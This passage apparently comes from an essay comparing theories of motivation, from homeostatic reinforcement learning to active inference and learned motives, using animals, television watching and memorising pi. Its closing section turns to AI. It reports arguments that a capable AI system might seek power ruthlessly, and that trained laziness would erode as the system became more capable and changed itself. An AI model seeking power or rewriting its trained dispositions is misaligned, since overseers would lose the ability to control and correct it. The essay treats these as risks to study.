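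The theory explains rest much less well. A well-fed lion that lies down for days saves energy, but it is choosing one of the least varied lives available to it. The theory explains wheel running little better, since the mouse repeats the same movement and stays in place. Memorising pi may open up a few opportunities, as it did for the vegetable seller who became a coach, but a person who wanted variety would be unlikely to spend a year preparing to recite a fixed list of digits.

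Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues describe an agent that receives an intrinsic reward for variety at each step and maximises the discounted sum of those rewards. They write that they "abandon the idea of reward maximization", but they abandon only external reward.

### Avoiding surprise

Active inference, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues developed, is another attempt to do without reward. In this theory, an animal expects to be in certain conditions, such as warm and well fed, and acts to make the expectation come true and so minimise surprise. The surprise of an event with probability p is −ln p. If a squirrel expects to be full 90 per cent of the time and hungry the other 10 per cent, being full has a surprise of about 0.11 and being hungry about 2.30. The squirrel therefore eats to avoid hunger, the more surprising condition.

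These expectations can do the same work as a set point. Suppose the animal expects its food level to follow a bell curve centred on 10. With a suitable width for the curve, its surprise is

(10 − h)² + a constant

This is the drive from the homeostatic model plus a number the animal can't change, so minimising surprise will lead it to eat at 4 and stop at 10, as before. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* also notes that its homeostatic model can be seen as minimising surprise.

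A standard objection is that an animal could avoid surprise by sitting in a dark, quiet room. The mice with water in their cages had something close to such a room, yet they kept going into the labyrinth. Friston and his colleagues reply that animals do not expect to spend their lives in dark rooms, so staying in one would surprise them. In fuller versions of the theory, animals also look for information that reduces their uncertainty, which leads them to explore.

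This answers the objection, but if mice run because they expect to run, and Lu practised because he expected to be a record holder, the expectation is no more informative than a reward inferred from the behaviour. We can convert any list of rewards into expectations by making more rewarding outcomes more probable. As with reward maximisation, researchers therefore have to measure or specify the expectations before using them to explain what an animal does.

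### Bundles of learned motives

TurnTrout's distinction between being shaped by reward and aiming at it suggests a different kind of theory. Reward may leave a person with many separate motives, each active in circumstances like those in which she learned it. For example, seeing the sofa after dinner encourages her to watch television, while a call from a friend encourages her to go out. What she does depends on which motives are active and how strong they are, and she may not be maximising anything overall.

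Suppose that a woman's motive to watch television has a strength of 5 in her living room and 1 at her office, while her motive to sleep well has a strength of 3 in both places. She plans an early night while at the office, but watches another episode once she is in her living room. She might buy a lock for the television during her lunch break. Present bias, the pull of immediate rewards, would also explain this, but then she should watch just as much in an unfamiliar hotel room, whereas she should watch less there if her living room prompts her to watch.

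Jensen's and Adams's rats may have kept pressing for food out of habit, which would fit this theory. But learned motives can't be the whole explanation. Bees rolled balls without training, and the rats that craved salt changed their behaviour before experience could have strengthened a new motive. Learning also depends on the animal already finding something rewarding. The theory therefore works best for explaining how learning changes an animal that starts with innate drives like those in the homeostatic model.

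Hamidi and Deacon suggest another way an animal could acquire many motives without maximising a single quantity. Evolution has produced flight, sight and hearing without a separate measure of each. In their account, natural selection keeps whatever survives long enough to reproduce. They propose that a similar process could select among patterns of brain activity within an animal's lifetime, and could even produce new rewards. They acknowledge that the brain mechanisms are hypothetical.

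A process that kept any behaviour that was good enough could easily leave a person with some useless pastimes. It might explain television and pi, but it would explain almost any harmless hobby equally well. To test it, researchers would have to specify what a pastime must achieve to be kept, then find some that disappear because they don't achieve it.

### The cases side by side

| Theory | Resting when full | Exploring and wheel running | Hours of television | Memorising pi |
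|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximising return, with intrinsic rewards and effort costs | Yes, when more food isn't worth the effort | If movement or information is rewarding | If it is pleasant and easy, but the viewer should not pay to be stopped | If mastery or fame is rewarding enough |
| Homeostatic reinforcement learning | Yes, at the set point | Only with a further need, such as exercise | Only with a further need, such as company | Only with a further need, such as competence |
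| Maximum occupancy | Only to save energy | Exploring, yes; long runs in a wheel, no | No | No, unless it leads to more varied opportunities |
| Active inference | Yes, if the animal expects to be full and still | Exploring, while there is something to learn | If the viewer expects to watch | If the memoriser expects to succeed |
| Learned motives | If resting has been rewarding before | If similar activity has been rewarding before | Yes, in familiar surroundings, even with regret | If early practice brought praise or satisfaction |

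The maximum occupancy principle makes the clearest predictions, but several of them look wrong. The other theories avoid this problem mostly by adding conditions, such as "if mastery is rewarding". These theories can be tested only when someone measures the condition separately, as researchers did when they made rats press a bar to get a run or asked television viewers how they felt.

Homeostatic reinforcement learning explains eating and rest best, because researchers can measure hunger and salt levels without watching what the animal chooses. It adds little to the claim that play and hobbies are intrinsically rewarding. Learned motives can explain failures of self-control that a maximiser with a constant discount factor γ would not have. A combination of innate needs, intrinsic rewards and learned motives is therefore more plausible than any one theory, but it is also harder to refute because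 it has more parts to adjust.

### Minimisers that maximise

Homeostatic reinforcement learning is still a form of maximisation, even though the animal stops when it has enough. The formula in *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* (2024) is the ordinary discounted sum of rewards. Under the maximum occupancy principle, the animal maximises variety instead of food. Active inference minimises surprise, which is the same as maximising negative surprise. Of the theories in the table, only learned motives leave open the possibility that an animal maximises nothing.

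A simple thermostat does not maximise anything over time either. If somebody leaves a window open in winter, the thermostat keeps the heating on and never closes the window. An agent that planned to minimise temperature errors over the whole winter would close it. The important difference is that the agent looks ahead. Describing its aim as maximising instead of minimising would not change that.

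We can tell a patient maximiser from an animal that always does whatever reduces its error most at once by offering a choice in which the better option first makes the animal hungrier. Suppose its food level is 6, so its drive is 16. It can eat a small snack here and rise to 7, for a reward of 7. Or it can walk to a better place, falling to 5 on the way, and then eat until it reaches 10. The walk brings a reward of −9 and the meal brings 25, so with a γ of 0.9 the two together are worth 13.5. The patient maximiser will walk, and the other animal will take the snack.

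Animals sometimes accept a larger error now to avoid one later. Alcohol cools a rat's body, and rats that repeatedly receive it in the same surroundings begin to warm up there in advance. If they then receive salt water instead, they become warmer than normal. A simple thermostat would not heat a body already at the right temperature. Learning could produce this response without deliberate planning, but the response shows that some biological control systems anticipate errors. Slime Mold Time Mold could add anticipation to their governors, which would make the governors still more like reward maximisers.

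### From lazy people to AI

Based on their theory, Slime Mold Time Mold suggest that engineers might build AI systems that also minimise errors, like their imaginary postal system.

A participant in an online discussion reached a similar conclusion from how people's goals change. People are far more capable than other apes, but they don't seem to have one fixed goal that controls everything they do and that they protect from change. Many who worry about AI expect a very capable system to have such a goal. Some people give up meat because they come to care about animals, and others lose their religious faith and have to find a new purpose. A mathematician may be passionate about a subject she had never heard of as a child. Some people have children because they expect parenthood to change what they value. The participant added that people seek less power than a maximiser would, and often want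 it for its own sake.

These examples are good evidence that people don't consciously hold a single fixed goal. They don't rule out reward maximisation, because the same reward system can lead someone to different goals as she learns what is rewarding. An agent that wants only to protect animals should refuse a pill that would make it love chess and stop caring about animals, while an agent that wants only reward should take the pill if it expects chess to be more rewarding. A person who looks forward to parenthood changing her is more like the agent that wants reward.

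Another participant replied that homeostasis is a better example of a human goal than moral or religious values. People may change their beliefs, but they still need food, warmth and safety, and it is very hard to talk them out of it. They have also transformed much of the world to meet those needs. The first participant answered that some people starve themselves to death or become martyrs for a cause, so bodily needs do not always come first. The second participant then settled for the weaker claim that these needs are much more stable than most human aims. That is plausible, but it does not explain the aims that change.

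People may also hold back from seeking power because other people's approval is rewarding. One AI safety researcher proposes that this reward is innate and works even when a person only imagines what someone else would think. If he is right, human restraint comes from a particular reward rather than from a lack of maximisation, and an AI system without that reward might not hold back. He expects future systems to be ruthless unless they have something similar.

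*It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, part of the online material for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that lazy people are not easily satisfied. Someone who claims to have no great ambitions might still ask a friendly genie to wipe out malaria. A lazy person who had the chance might also build a hard-working servant to do everything for him.

The article predicts that developers could train an AI system to act lazy, but that the laziness would not last as the system became more capable and changed itself. This is mainly because pushing the world in some direction seems a simpler and more stable way to plan than pushing a little and then stopping. This judgement is based on earlier AI research, so the behaviour of dogs and people is weak evidence for or against it.

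The argument about the servant is easier to assess, because its strength depends on why an agent is lazy. The forager who gained 12√t − 3t from t hours of work did best to stop after four hours, because each hour of work took 3 units off its gain. If a servant did the work and the forager lost nothing, the gain would be 12√t, which keeps rising, so the forager would want the servant to continue indefinitely. But a satiated animal at its set point of 10 doesn't want more food, even if a servant fetches it.

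Even that animal would like to be sure of staying at 10. The squirrel's first store was worth 4 because there was a 25 per cent chance of finding no food in the morning. Suppose it now has enough stores to reduce the risk of going hungry to 1 per cent. Removing that last risk is worth only 0.16, so the squirrel probably wouldn't climb a tree to do it, but it should accept if another squirrel offered to do the climbing for nothing.
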